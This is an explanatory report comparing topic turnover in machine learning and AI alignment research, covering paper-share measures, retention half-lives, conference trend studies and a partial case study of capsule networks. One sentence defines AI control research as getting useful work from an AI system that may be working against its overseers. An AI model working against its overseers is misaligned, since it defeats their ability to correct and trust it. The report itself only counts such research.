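# Rise and fall of research topics in machine learning and in AI alignment: a comparison

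## What it means for a research topic to go in and out of fashion

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns to do a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers in the field have repeatedly taken up a method in large numbers and then left it. Well-known examples are capsule networks, a design for recognising images; the many variants of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images through competition between two networks; neural architecture search, the automatic design of networks; and defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model.

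AI alignment is a younger and much smaller field than machine learning. Its researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to prevent serious harm from highly capable systems that do not. Topics also come and go in alignment, but the speed and the reasons may differ from those in machine learning. The speed and the reasons need separate evidence, because researchers who drop ideas quickly may be learning fast or chasing novelty.

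### Two fields that share people and conferences

Universities and companies both do machine learning research. The sample in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers January 2020 to March 2025 and includes 3,140 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from universities and 1,272 from companies. Most work in the field appears at annual peer-reviewed conferences, and journals matter less. For *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) collected 80,814 papers accepted from 2017 to 2025 at five of these conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which are general, ACL for language and CVPR for computer vision. Researchers often post a paper on arXiv, an open repository without peer review, while they wait for a conference's decision. The same paper can then easily be counted twice, which is one reason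 Roytburg and Miller (2025) left arXiv out of their data for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

Alignment has far fewer full-time researchers. Many sources use the wider label "AI safety", which also covers related work such as protection against misuse. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts technical AI safety at about 600 full-time staff in 67 active organisations. These figures are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. A commenter noticed that each revision had raised the numbers for earlier years, and suggested that the true total might be 50% higher or even double. The total also depends heavily on who is counted. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, Arb Research's annual list of current work, gives a rough figure of more than 500 people just for adjusting models' behaviour in the teams that finish training them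 at the large laboratories.

The employers are of several kinds. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists 35 laboratories, including the companies Anthropic, Google and Meta; nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; university groups; and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute.

Alignment researchers publish in more places than machine learning researchers do. Besides conferences, workshops and arXiv, they use their organisations' own reports and the Alignment Forum, a website that *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) presented as a new hub for technical alignment research. The bar for a post is deliberately low. The Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* gives the rule of thumb that anything worth raising with a colleague in the lab is welcome. The organisers of the Alignment Journal,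 a peer-reviewed venue that began inviting papers in 2026, describe alignment research as scattered, with no main outlet.

A count of conference papers therefore misses much alignment research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers about safety, 37 dealt with agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is. Only two dealt with control, the attempt to get useful work safely from an AI system that may be working against its overseers. The *Shallow review* lists 22 outputs on control for about one year. Some of the gap arises because Silva gave each paper a single main category, but much of the work on control evidently appeared outside these conferences.

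The alignment research that does reach the conferences is part of machine learning. Silva found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), nearly all of them at general machine learning and language conferences. Most of the authors also seem to work on safety only briefly. Roytburg and Miller, who define safety more broadly, found 9,634 authors who had published only safety papers, of whom 1,233 had written two or more. The two fields also share methods. Khanbayov and Kurban list mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a network performs, among the fastest-growing topics in machine learning, and the *Shallow review* lists the same work as alignment. Benjamin Van Roy, who leads a reinforcement learning team at Google DeepMind, is also a senior editor of the Alignment Journal.

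Machine learning and AI alignment are not independent samples. When a new kind of model changes what researchers in both fields work on, topic turnover rises in both, so this shared rise is weak evidence about alignment in particular. Counting the same papers in both fields also makes any real difference between them look smaller.

### Topics, agendas and the need for a baseline

A *research topic* is a method or problem that many papers share. Studies of machine learning trends usually count by topic, and in practice a topic is a label. Khanbayov and Kurban used software to pick out keywords from titles, then merged variants so that "LLM" and "large language models" counted together.

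A *research agenda* is a line of alignment work with a shared aim and an account of how reaching that aim would reduce risk. One agenda may span several topics and organisations. The *Shallow review* covers about 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* page acknowledges that the unit is loosely defined, since any one of similar methods, similar aims or a common circle of leaders and collaborators can be enough to group work into an agenda.

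*Turnover* is the rate at which others replace a field's active topics or agendas. A *fashion cycle* is a fast rise in attention to a topic followed by a fall, and the term is neutral about whether researchers were right to come or right to leave. Such cycles are common. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, followed 72 fields on arXiv and fitted to each a lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, which climbs quickly and declines more slowly:

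G(t) = (1/β) · e^(−(t−α)/β) · exp(−e^(−(t−α)/β))

Here t is the time since the field's first paper, α is the time of the peak and β sets the width. The curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields. But Singh and colleagues kept only fields with a single peak at least three years from either end of the data, so their result describes the shape of a rise and fall and cannot show that every field has one. Scholars also disagree about the stages in between, and *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) cites one scheme with four stages and another with five.

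We can't tell whether losing half of a field's agendas in five years is a lot without a *baseline*, the rate and causes of turnover in a comparison field. *Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary* (Bentley, 2008) shows why a baseline is needed. It starts with a model in which no idea is better than any other. In each generation, N individuals each copy a keyword from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, except for a small fraction μ who invent a new one. The list of the most popular keywords still keeps changing. If two keywords in a top ten are replaced, turnover is 20%, and copying alone is enough to produce it.

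Bentley then looked at the keywords of papers citing four influential works. The five most popular keywords kept changing throughout the data among papers citing the two social science works, while the changes almost stopped among those citing the two physics works. This is only four cases, and many physics journals make authors choose keywords from a fixed list, which may explain some of the contrast. Still, the normal rate of change can clearly differ between fields. It is also normal for topics to be short-lived. *TELS*, a study of keywords in the social science papers of the journal *PNAS* from 1990 to 2021, found that most did not last. A finding that most alignment agendas fade would therefore be unremarkable without a comparison to a similar field. Machine learning is the obvious choice because the two fields have so much of their setting in common, although the people and papers they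 share make the comparison less clear.

### How a topic ends

A topic can lose its researchers in at least six ways.

- It fails a *re-test*, an experiment that compares a popular method with simpler or older ones under equal conditions. The advantage that drew people in turns out to be small or absent.
- A rival method for the same task takes its researchers, and the topic is then *displaced*. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Espresso*, caught one such change in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. In mid-2024 about a quarter of the papers in their collection on that subject mentioned training on human feedback. By early 2025 about 65% mentioned GRPO, a newer training algorithm.
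- It succeeds so fully that it becomes standard practice and authors stop naming it as a separate subject. Such a topic is *absorbed*.
- It goes *dormant*: few new results appear, though nobody has refuted or replaced it.
- It loses its sponsor. A company closes the team, a funder stops paying, or the one person who drove the work leaves.
- Researchers merely rename it and carry on.

These endings can combine, and they all look alike on a graph of paper counts. At ACL, the label "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021, and Khanbayov and Kurban report that the broader label "large language models" then took over. Researchers had not given up pre-training, so the topic could be called absorbed or renamed, but someone who saw only the graph might think it had failed. Broad labels are especially misleading. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020) shows that clustering, the sorting of data into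 groups, became less prominent in the machine learning literature, often because more specific problems and methods had replaced it.

The end of an alignment agenda is even harder to classify, because people seldom record it. The *Shallow review* searched for technical critiques of each agenda and found them somewhat rare. It also had to separate a "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive from groups that were still working but had published nothing that year, and would otherwise have looked inactive.

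### Measuring the rise and the fall

The number of papers on a topic is a poor guide by itself because the whole field is growing. The remedy is the topic's *share*:

share = n / N

where n is the number of papers on the topic in a given year and N the number of all papers in the field that year. Suppose, with invented figures, that a field publishes 2,000 papers in one year and 100 of them concern a certain method. The share is 5%. Three years later the field publishes 5,000 papers, 150 of them on the method. The count has risen by half, and yet the share has dropped to 3%. More people may be working on the method than ever, while a smaller part of the field chooses it.

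The same thing happens in real data. Du and colleagues found that the shares of papers on large language models and on diffusion models (which generate images by removing noise step by step) were falling while the counts still rose. Measuring share instead of count also makes a large difference for safety papers. In Silva's data, their count grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, but their share grew about 13-fold.

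n is often only a *proxy count*, the number of papers that match a set of search words. "Alignment" is an awkward search word because it also refers to matching up images or genetic sequences.

*Time to peak* is the time from a topic's first appearance to its highest share. Du and colleagues found a median of eight months for topics in papers that users of the website Hugging Face had picked out as notable. The median time for a topic to fall from its peak to half of it was one month. This quick fall probably reflects chance more than a rush to abandon topics, because the data are monthly and a topic needed only 15 papers to qualify. A small topic that has one unusually busy month will often halve in the next by chance.

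For whole lists of topics or agendas a better measure is *annual retention*, r, the fraction of those active in one year that are still active the next:

r = (items active in both years) / (items active in the first year)

If r stays constant, a fraction r² is left after two years and r^t after t years. The *half-life* is the time until half are gone. Setting r^t = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

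half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(r)

An annual retention of 0.9 gives a half-life of 6.6 years, 0.8 gives 3.1 years, and 0.5 gives exactly one year. If the lists are more than a year apart, annual retention is a root of the fraction that survives. For example, if 32 of 50 agendas survive two years, r is the square root of 0.64, or 0.8. The formula assumes that old and new items are equally likely to disappear, which may well be false. It also leaves out arrivals, so a field can have high retention and still change quickly if new items greatly outnumber the old ones. This half-life describes how long items survive on a list, so it is not comparable with the one-month figure from Du and colleagues, which describes the height of a peak.

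### Counting methods in one field and agendas in the other

Counted as a single topic, reinforcement learning looks like one of the steadiest subjects in machine learning. Khanbayov and Kurban counted about 138 papers on it in 2017 and 1,202 in 2025, with growth in every year between. Over the same period its sub-topics kept replacing one another, so counting the same papers by training method shows rapid turnover.

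A hypothetical example shows how much longer a research agenda can last than the methods it uses. A method with an annual retention of 0.7 has a half-life of 1.9 years. In this example, an agenda always uses three such methods, replaces any that drops out, and ends only if all three fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, each year. The agenda's retention is therefore 0.973 and its half-life is about 25 years, even though its researchers abandon methods just as often as anyone else.

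Lists of agendas can also suggest changes that never happened. The 2025 *Shallow review* split and merged agendas from the 2024 edition and replaced its top-level division into "control" and "understanding" with one into "black-box" and "white-box" work. Anyone matching the two lists by name would wrongly count some agendas as ended and others as new. Entries within a single edition also differ in scope. The same list includes sparse coding, a method for splitting a network's internal signals into interpretable parts, and agent foundations, a whole programme of theory.

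A fair comparison matches methods with methods, or programmes with programmes. Where the data do not allow that, one should expect alignment agendas to have a longer half-life than machine learning methods, even if researchers in both fields changed their minds equally often.

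## What paper counts show about machine learning topics

Paper counts are a good way to detect a new machine learning topic but a poor way to detect one in decline. Khanbayov and Kurban provide the most detailed recent figures. The five conferences they studied accepted 2,445 main-track papers in 2017, 8,733 in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, an average increase of 29.9% a year. At that rate, almost any topic that people still work on will have a rising count.

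Khanbayov and Kurban picked out keywords with KeyBERT, a program that represents a document and its phrases as lists of numbers and ranks each phrase by how close its meaning is to that of the whole document. The counts depend heavily on how broadly a label is defined. In 2025 the phrase "language model" appeared in the keywords of 3,720 papers, but the label "large language models" alone covered about 1,296. Reinforcement learning had about 1,202 papers that year with its sub-topics and about 595 without them. The figures below use the broader counts.

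### Abrupt rises and a steady one

Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Diffusion models rose just as suddenly, from about 128 papers in 2022 to 757 in 2023, 1,696 in 2024 and 2,101 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban call this pattern a topical phase transition, in which a topic stays marginal for years and then surges at several conferences within one to three years. Language models even reached CVPR, a computer vision conference that had no papers on large language models before 2020.

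Reinforcement learning is their contrasting case, with growth every year and no jump. As a share of all papers, though, it hardly moved.

| Topic | Earlier year | Later year | Count multiplied by | Share multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 138 of 2,445 in 2017 (5.6%) | 1,202 of 19,800 in 2025 (6.1%) | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| Language models | 944 of 12,121 in 2023 (7.8%) | 3,720 of 19,800 in 2025 (18.8%) | 3.9 | 2.4 |
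| Diffusion models, rising | 128 of 8,733 in 2022 (1.5%) | 1,696 of 14,399 in 2024 (11.8%) | 13 | 8.0 |
| Diffusion models, latest year | 1,696 of 14,399 in 2024 (11.8%) | 2,101 of 19,800 in 2025 (10.6%) | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The number of reinforcement learning papers therefore grew almost entirely because the conferences grew. The topic's small gain in share may come from a change in the mix of conferences. The topic has its largest share at the general conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), which together went from 53% of the pooled papers in 2017 to 63% in 2025. The share of papers on diffusion models peaked before 2025, although the number of papers on them was highest that year.

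A topic can lose share quickly without losing a single researcher. If its output stays constant while the field grows by 29.9% a year, its share after t years is

share(t) = share(0) / 1.299^t

If a topic's paper count stays constant while the total number of papers grows 29.9% a year, its share halves in ln(2) / ln(1.299), or about 2.6 years. After eight years, 12% of the original share remains. Neural machine translation, the use of neural networks to translate between languages, is close to this case. At ACL, it peaked in 2019 with 64 of the 1,448 accepted papers, and its count has been roughly flat since 2022. Even if ACL had accepted 64 papers on it again in 2025, its share would have dropped from 4.4% to 1.4%.

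Pooling conferences that grow at different speeds also distorts topic shares. CVPR supplied 32% of the papers in 2017 and 14% in 2025, because the other conferences grew faster. A vision topic with a constant share of CVPR papers would have lost more than half its share of the pool.

### How often a fast start stalls

Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether they could predict a surge, and the test's failures are more useful here than its successes.

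1. Take every topic with at least ten papers in 2022. There were 223.
2. Flag a topic if it meets all four criteria. It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years. Its count multiplied by at least 2.5 in one of the two latest yearly intervals. It appeared at three or more of the five conferences. It had between 5 and 300 papers that year.
3. Look at 2023 to 2025, and say that a topic exploded if its best year had at least three times as many papers as 2022.

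The numerical thresholds came only from 2017 to 2021 data, so later events could not influence them. Of the 223 topics, 30 (13.5%) exploded. The criteria flagged 71 topics, of which 19 (27%) exploded, twice the rate for all topics. Of the 152 topics without a flag, 11 (7%) exploded. Two of those 11, interpretability and generative models, grew more than fourfold but were too old to meet the first criterion.

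The other 52 topics, 73% of all those flagged, did not triple. They had all recently grown very fast and spread to several conferences, so machine learning topics that start fast usually stall, at least by this definition. The best-known false alarms are federated learning (training one model on many devices without pooling their data), contrastive learning (training a model to tell matching pairs of examples from mismatched ones), offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed record of past behaviour) and causal inference.

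But a topic can fail to triple in three years and still gain on the rest of the field. The total number of papers was 1.39 times its 2022 level in 2023, 1.65 times in 2024 and 2.27 times in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban give each false alarm's highest count as a multiple of its 2022 count, but don't say which year it came from. Dividing that multiple by the field's growth to each year gives the possible changes in the topic's share of papers.

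| False alarm | Best count relative to 2022 | Share relative to 2022 if the best year was 2023 | If it was 2024 | If it was 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Causal inference | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Contrastive learning | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Federated learning and causal inference each had a larger share in their best year, whichever year that was, than in 2022. Offline reinforcement learning's share probably fell somewhat. The 73% is therefore the proportion of fast-rising topics that stopped rising so fast, and the proportion that researchers abandoned must be smaller. How much smaller depends on what happened after each topic's best year.

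The test also has two faults, which suggest that the true stall rate for fast risers is, if anything, above 73%. First, although the thresholds were set without data from later years, Khanbayov and Kurban used later years when choosing what to measure. They made that choice after examining five successful topics, one of which, 3D Gaussian splatting (a way of building a three-dimensional scene out of many small blurred blobs), only emerged at CVPR in 2024. Second, the ranking of topics lists "diffusion model" and "diffusion models" separately. If the test did the same, its 19 successes include fewer than 19 separate events.

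In the 2025 data, 126 topics meet all four criteria, including reasoning, world models (learned simulations of how an environment changes) and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. At the earlier hit rate, about 34 of the 126 would triple.

### Topics that lost ground

In *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), Muntakim, Khan and colleagues list declining topics directly. They collected 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 on language, vision and machine learning, and linked pairs of papers by type of relation, such as one paper extending another, addressing its stated limitation or disputing its claim. They also grouped the papers into topics and divided the number of papers on each topic from 2022–2024 by the number from 2019–2021.

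The five steepest declines were all in machine learning. Classical inference methods had a ratio of 0.51, theory of fairness 0.58, offline reinforcement learning 0.65, the training of very deep networks 0.85 and learning on graphs 0.88. At the other end, a topic centred on diffusion models had a ratio of 2.70.

Muntakim and colleagues aimed to sample about 1,500 papers per field and year, however many the conferences published. Their ratios therefore behave more like changes in share, and do not support their description of the declines as falls in the absolute number of papers. Their machine learning papers all come from NeurIPS, which by Khanbayov and Kurban's totals accepted 5,660 papers in 2019–2021 and 9,940 in 2022–2024, or 1.76 times as many. If the two samples were about equal in size, a ratio of 0.65 would mean the actual number of papers rose by about 14%. Under the same assumption,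 only classical inference would have had fewer papers.

This correction also removes an apparent conflict over offline reinforcement learning, which declined in one data set and grew in the other. The number of papers on it probably rose, but more slowly than the total for the field. The two data sets may also use the label differently. Muntakim and colleagues sorted their papers into roughly 30 clusters, averaging about a thousand papers each, and named each cluster after its most central paper, so the one labelled offline reinforcement learning may well contain much of reinforcement learning.

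*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 104,482 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It reports flat or declining numbers of papers on neural machine translation and on graph neural networks, which learn from data arranged as points and connections. The machine translation result agrees with the ACL figures, but the graph network result conflicts with that of Khanbayov and Kurban, who found steady growth.

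Missing papers may explain the difference. Xue and colleagues have 25,538 papers for 2024 and 18,145 for 2025. They have 7,269 papers for 2025 from their group of core machine learning conferences, but ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS alone accepted 12,391. They chart each topic's growth or decline by comparing its 2025 count with its 2023 count. Their collection shrank between those years, so a topic with a constant share would appear to decline by about 7% a year.

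Over a longer period, fewer topics decline than talk of fads suggests. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, analysed 494,311 papers published between 1990 and 2021 in 41 conferences and 139 journals. Their model treats each paper as a mixture of 150 topics, each a set of words that tend to occur together. Popularity rose for 45 topics, stayed roughly stable for 71 and declined for 34 (23%).

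These topics are broad, however, averaging about 3,300 papers each, so a small method that came and went within a few years would be counted as part of one of them. Much narrower units give almost the opposite result. *Measuring scientific buzz* (Vasan and West, 2018), a preliminary study, followed author-chosen keywords that first appeared on AI papers between 2003 and 2014. Nearly 80% did not last beyond their first year, and only about 9% ever appeared in more than four papers. Keywords from conference papers disappeared sooner than those from journals. These figures exaggerate how often ideas die out, because many keywords are names of single systems or odd variants of common terms. But they do show how many labels disappear before they could reach the minimum of ten papers a year used in a study like Khanbayov and Kurban's.

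The sources disagree on whether attention has become concentrated on fewer topics. Zhou and colleagues measured inequality between topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics are the same size and approaches 1 when one topic accounts for everything. It fell until about 2012, then rose as deep learning (neural networks with many layers) spread. The five largest topics also account for a growing share of papers at ACL. Du and colleagues, by contrast, found that diversity among popular papers, measured by Shannon entropy, stayed flat from 2023 to 2026, with new topics still arriving every month. However, their labels are open-ended, so a new phrase easily counts as a new topic, which would keep measured diversity high. Concentration matters for turnover because shares add up to 100%, so when a few topics grow very large, the others lose share even if researchers think as well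 of them as before.

### Declines that reversed

A research topic's decline may not be permanent, as the history of neural networks shows. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, an article by Hao (2019) for *MIT Technology Review*, tracked words in every abstract in the AI section of arXiv up to November 2018. Around the turn of the century, words tied to hand-written rules, such as "logic" and "constraint", fell the most in use, while words tied to machine learning, such as "data" and "network", rose the most. Several methods then competed for years, including support vector machines, which separate two classes of data by the widest possible margin. Neural networks pulled ahead after 2012, when a team at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by more than ten percentage points.

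*Topic Space Trajectories* shows the same movement in about 61,000 machine learning papers from 32 conferences and journals. Two of the three largest topics in the late 1980s concerned neural networks. Both declined over the following years, while support vector machines became popular as a more efficient alternative. At NeurIPS, work on the design of neural networks began to recover around 2010. The other data sets fit this account. The multilayer perceptron, a simple early kind of neural network, was the largest topic in Zhou and colleagues' data in the early 1990s, and Vasan and West found that "neural networks" had the strongest burst of any keyword, between 1991 and 2000.

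Someone counting papers in 2005 could reasonably have concluded that neural networks were a past fashion. In this report's terms, the topic was partly displaced and partly dormant, and no one could have predicted its return from the counts alone.

Hao also draws a bolder conclusion, that each decade has had its own dominant technique: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. The abstracts begin only in 1993, so the earlier half of this sequence comes from conventional history, not from the count. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that the 2020s should be no different, and the article suggested that the era of deep learning might soon end. This pattern, picked out in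 hindsight, has predicted the 2020s poorly, since the language models and diffusion models that took over the conferences after 2022 are themselves deep neural networks.

### Why rises are easier to count than falls

Most of these studies set out to find growth. Khanbayov and Kurban define and test for an explosion, but they do not define a collapse. Their popularity score adds a topic's average size to its recent growth, so a topic that was once large and is now shrinking drops down the list. Their data also cover too few years. They end in 2025, which gave a topic that surged in 2023 only two more years in which to fall, and they omit the years before 2017, when many older methods declined.

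The choice of topics can hide falls as well. Ofer and Linial (2023), in *What's next?*, studied 125 topics, mostly from the life sciences, in the medical database PubMed. They measured shares, not counts, yet the average share of their topics rose over time. One explanation they offer is that they had picked topics known today and so left out those that had vanished. A list of machine learning topics written from memory would have the same bias.

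Ofer and Linial also found that declining topics had an excess of review articles, which summarise earlier work, relative to original research. This excess may be a sign of decline that a plain count misses, since counting both kinds together would make such a topic look healthier than it is. Their evidence comes from biomedicine, and reviews may play a different role in machine learning, where the main conferences mostly publish new results.

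Some apparent trends come from quirks in the data rather than changes in research. One of the topics in *FutureLens* (2026), a study of how the subjects of scholarly papers change, consisted of "et", "al" and publication years. In *Topic Space Trajectories*, formatting codes from one publisher's files ended up in a topic on document retrieval. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence met only every second year until 2015, so topics common there seemed to rise and fall every other year. Such errors can produce both false rises and false falls, but false rises are easier to catch because there are recent papers to read.

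### Reasons, new names and rejected papers

Even accurate paper counts don't explain why a topic declined. Neural radiance fields, a method for reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from photographs, peaked at CVPR with 31 papers in 2023 and then declined. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest in one place that researchers moved to diffusion models, and in another they link the decline to the arrival of 3D Gaussian splatting, which had about 38 papers in 2025. The counts are consistent with either explanation or both.

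Labels can also imply a reason that nobody has checked. Du and colleagues sort topics into the stages of the Gartner Hype Cycle, a consultancy's scheme for how expectations of new technology rise and fall. They place a topic in the "trough of disillusionment" mainly when its recent share of papers is below 65% of its peak and not recovering. Large language models and diffusion models are both in this stage, even though their paper counts are rising. The rule uses only paper counts, so it doesn't measure whether anyone was disillusioned.

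The links that Muntakim and colleagues built between papers come closer to recording why researchers leave a topic, but they contain few refutations. Only 1.5% of the 573,126 links are labelled "dispute". When three people checked 15 of these, they judged about 63% correct, because phrases such as "unlike previous work" often introduce a different method without disputing the earlier one. Either machine learning researchers seldom argue in print against the topics they leave, or this method misses it when they do.

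A topic's keyword count can also fall because the topic has succeeded. *Trends and fads in machine learning*, a post by the company deepsense.ai on three years of papers submitted to ICLR, reports that "deep learning" fell from 19% of keywords to 11% between the 2018 and 2020 conferences, probably because the method had become too obvious to mention. Deep learning was an absorbed topic, but a count of that keyword alone would class it as declining at a time when nearly everyone at the conference used it.

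Finally, most of these counts cover only published papers, a small and selected part of what researchers do. ICLR makes its submissions public. *Trends and fads in machine learning* gives 2,585 submissions for 2020, and Khanbayov and Kurban list 687 accepted papers, or 27%. If reviewers grow tired of a topic and reject more papers on it, its share of accepted papers will fall even if just as many people work on it. A change in reviewers' taste can also make a topic seem to boom. Khanbayov and Kurban's data also leave out workshop papers, where new topics often appear first. Conferences have no record of failed experiments that nobody wrote up, though such failures may be the most common reason researchers drop a method.

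## Capsule networks: a method that did not scale

Researchers left an unusually full record of what went wrong with capsule networks. The first working version came in October 2017 from a Google team in Toronto that included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. It was meant to compete with the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. Enthusiasm far exceeded results. A year later, Marchisio, Hanif and Shafique (2018) wrote in *CapsAcc* that capsule networks had already overtaken traditional deep networks.

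### What pooling discards

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image, and each filter responds wherever its feature appears. Many such networks then apply max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch. Pooling makes the network tolerant of small shifts, but it discards the feature's exact position within the patch. A network that detects eyes, a nose and a mouth may therefore classify an image as a face even when those parts are in the wrong places.

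In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) criticized convolution for handling shifts by design but not rotation, scaling or shearing. They argued that to handle those too, the number of filters or the amount of training data must grow exponentially with the number of ways the view can change.

Their remedy was to group neurons into capsules. A capsule outputs a vector, or list of numbers, instead of the single number that an ordinary neuron outputs. The vector's length represents the probability that a particular object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and slant. Tilting an object should therefore change the vector's direction but not its length.

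### Routing by agreement

Capsules in one layer represent parts, and capsules in the next represent wholes. For each image, the network has to compute which whole each part belongs to. Part capsule i outputs u(i), and whole capsule j outputs v(j).

1. Multiply each part's vector by a learned matrix to get a prediction of the whole's vector: û(j|i) = W(ij) · u(i). A nose at a certain angle, for instance, implies a face at a certain angle.
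2. Give every part–whole pair a score b(ij), starting at 0, and turn each part's scores into coupling coefficients that add up to 1: c(ij) = exp(b(ij)) / Σₖ exp(b(ik)).
3. Add up the weighted predictions for each whole: s(j) = Σᵢ c(ij) · û(j|i).
4. Squash the sum so that its length stays below 1 and its direction is unchanged: v(j) = [|s(j)|² / (1 + |s(j)|²)] · s(j) / |s(j)|.
5. Raise the score of each pair whose prediction matches the result: b(ij) ← b(ij) + û(j|i) · v(j). Return to step 2.

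The dot in step 5 is the scalar product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Sabour and colleagues recommended three passes through the loop. Ordinary training sets the matrices W, while the loop alone computes the coupling coefficients.

In an invented example, two parts, a loop and a straight stroke, could form a 9 or a 6. Both parts predict the vector (2, 0) for the 9. For the 6, the loop predicts (0, 2) and the stroke predicts the opposite, (0, −2). On the first pass all coefficients are 0.5, so the weighted sum for the 9 is (2, 0), which squashing shortens to (0.8, 0). The predictions for the 6 cancel to zero. Each part's score for the 9 then rises by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, while its score for the 6 stays at 0, so the new coefficient for the 9 is e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + 1), or 0.83.

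| Pass | Coefficient from each part to the 9 | Length of the 9's vector | Length of the 6's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0 |

### The first results

Sabour and colleagues tested a small network, CapsNet, mainly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They also tested it on overlaid pairs of digits and on affNIST, a version of MNIST with slightly rotated, sheared, resized and shifted digits.

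| Test | Convolutional baseline | CapsNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, error | 0.39% | 0.25% |
| Overlapping digits, error | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| affNIST, accuracy after training on digits that were only shifted | 66% | 79% |

On MNIST, CapsNet had 8.2 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 35.4 million for the baseline. On overlapping digits, it had fewer than half as many parameters as the baseline.

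The MNIST gain is tiny in absolute terms, with CapsNet misreading about 14 fewer of the 10,000 test images. Even less of this gain came from routing. With a single pass all the coefficients are still equal, so comparing one pass with three isolates the effect of agreement. The error was 0.34% with one pass and 0.35% with three. Extra passes helped only when training included a second network that redrew the digit from the vector of the correct digit's capsule, which forced that vector to carry detail. The error then fell from 0.29% with one pass to 0.25% with three, a difference of four images. On overlapping digits, the same increase in passes cut the error from 7.5% to 5.2%, a much more convincing result.

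The clearest warning was the result on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ensemble of seven CapsNets had an error of 10.6%, which Sabour and colleagues acknowledged was about what convolutional networks had achieved when first applied to the same data. They explained the result by saying that capsules tend to account for everything in an image, and the backgrounds in photographs vary too much for a network of reasonable size to model. They compared capsules to the early stage of a technology that later succeeded, and said capsules still needed many more small insights.

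### Better baselines

A capsule network's advantage over a convolutional network depends on which convolutional network it is compared with. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) identified five differences between CapsNet and the original baseline, and switched them on and off one at a time. For the main affNIST comparison, they stopped training each network when it reached about 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits, as Sabour and colleagues had done.

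| Network | Parameters | affNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional baseline | 35.4 million | 66% |
| CapsNet | 13.5 million | 79% |
| CapsNet without routing | 13.5 million | 81.8% |
| CapsNet without routing, parts sharing matrices | 7.5 million | 93.2% |
| Convolutional network with global average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.1% |

The best network in the table used CapsNet's own two convolutional layers and then averaged each feature over the whole image. This averaging was standard practice in image classification, and it discards far more positional information than max-pooling does. The network did best even though the test was meant to show the drawbacks of pooling. However, the changes of viewpoint in affNIST are modest, with rotations of at most 20 degrees, so the result provides little evidence about recognizing a solid object from behind.

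Averaging over the image worked badly on overlapping digits, and CapsNet clearly beat it. Routing helped on this task. A version trained on six million images reached 93.3% accuracy with routing and 90.1% without it. But the original baseline had used smaller filters than CapsNet. When Gu and colleagues gave the baseline filters of the same size, it reached 97.1%, compared with 95.2% for CapsNet.

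They therefore needed a different convolutional network to beat CapsNet on each test, and they conceded that no single one beat it on all of them. Filter size also explains less of the original affNIST gap than they suggest. With 7-by-7 filters in both networks, CapsNet still scored 75.8%, compared with 66.8% for the original type of baseline. CapsNet had an advantage over that design, but not over the one most people were already using.

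### Adding layers

The affNIST and overlapping-digit tests used a single routing layer. Capsules were supposed to become powerful with more routing layers, where edges would form parts, parts would form objects, and the strong couplings would trace a *parse tree*, a diagram of what belongs to what. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, 2023) looked for this tree in 121 architectures with one to eight routing layers, 81 for affNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10.

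They examined one design closely, training it ten times. It had five layers of capsules, with 16 in each of the first four and ten in the last.

- All 16 capsules in the first layer were active for every image. Their lengths therefore could not signal that a part was present in one image and absent from another.
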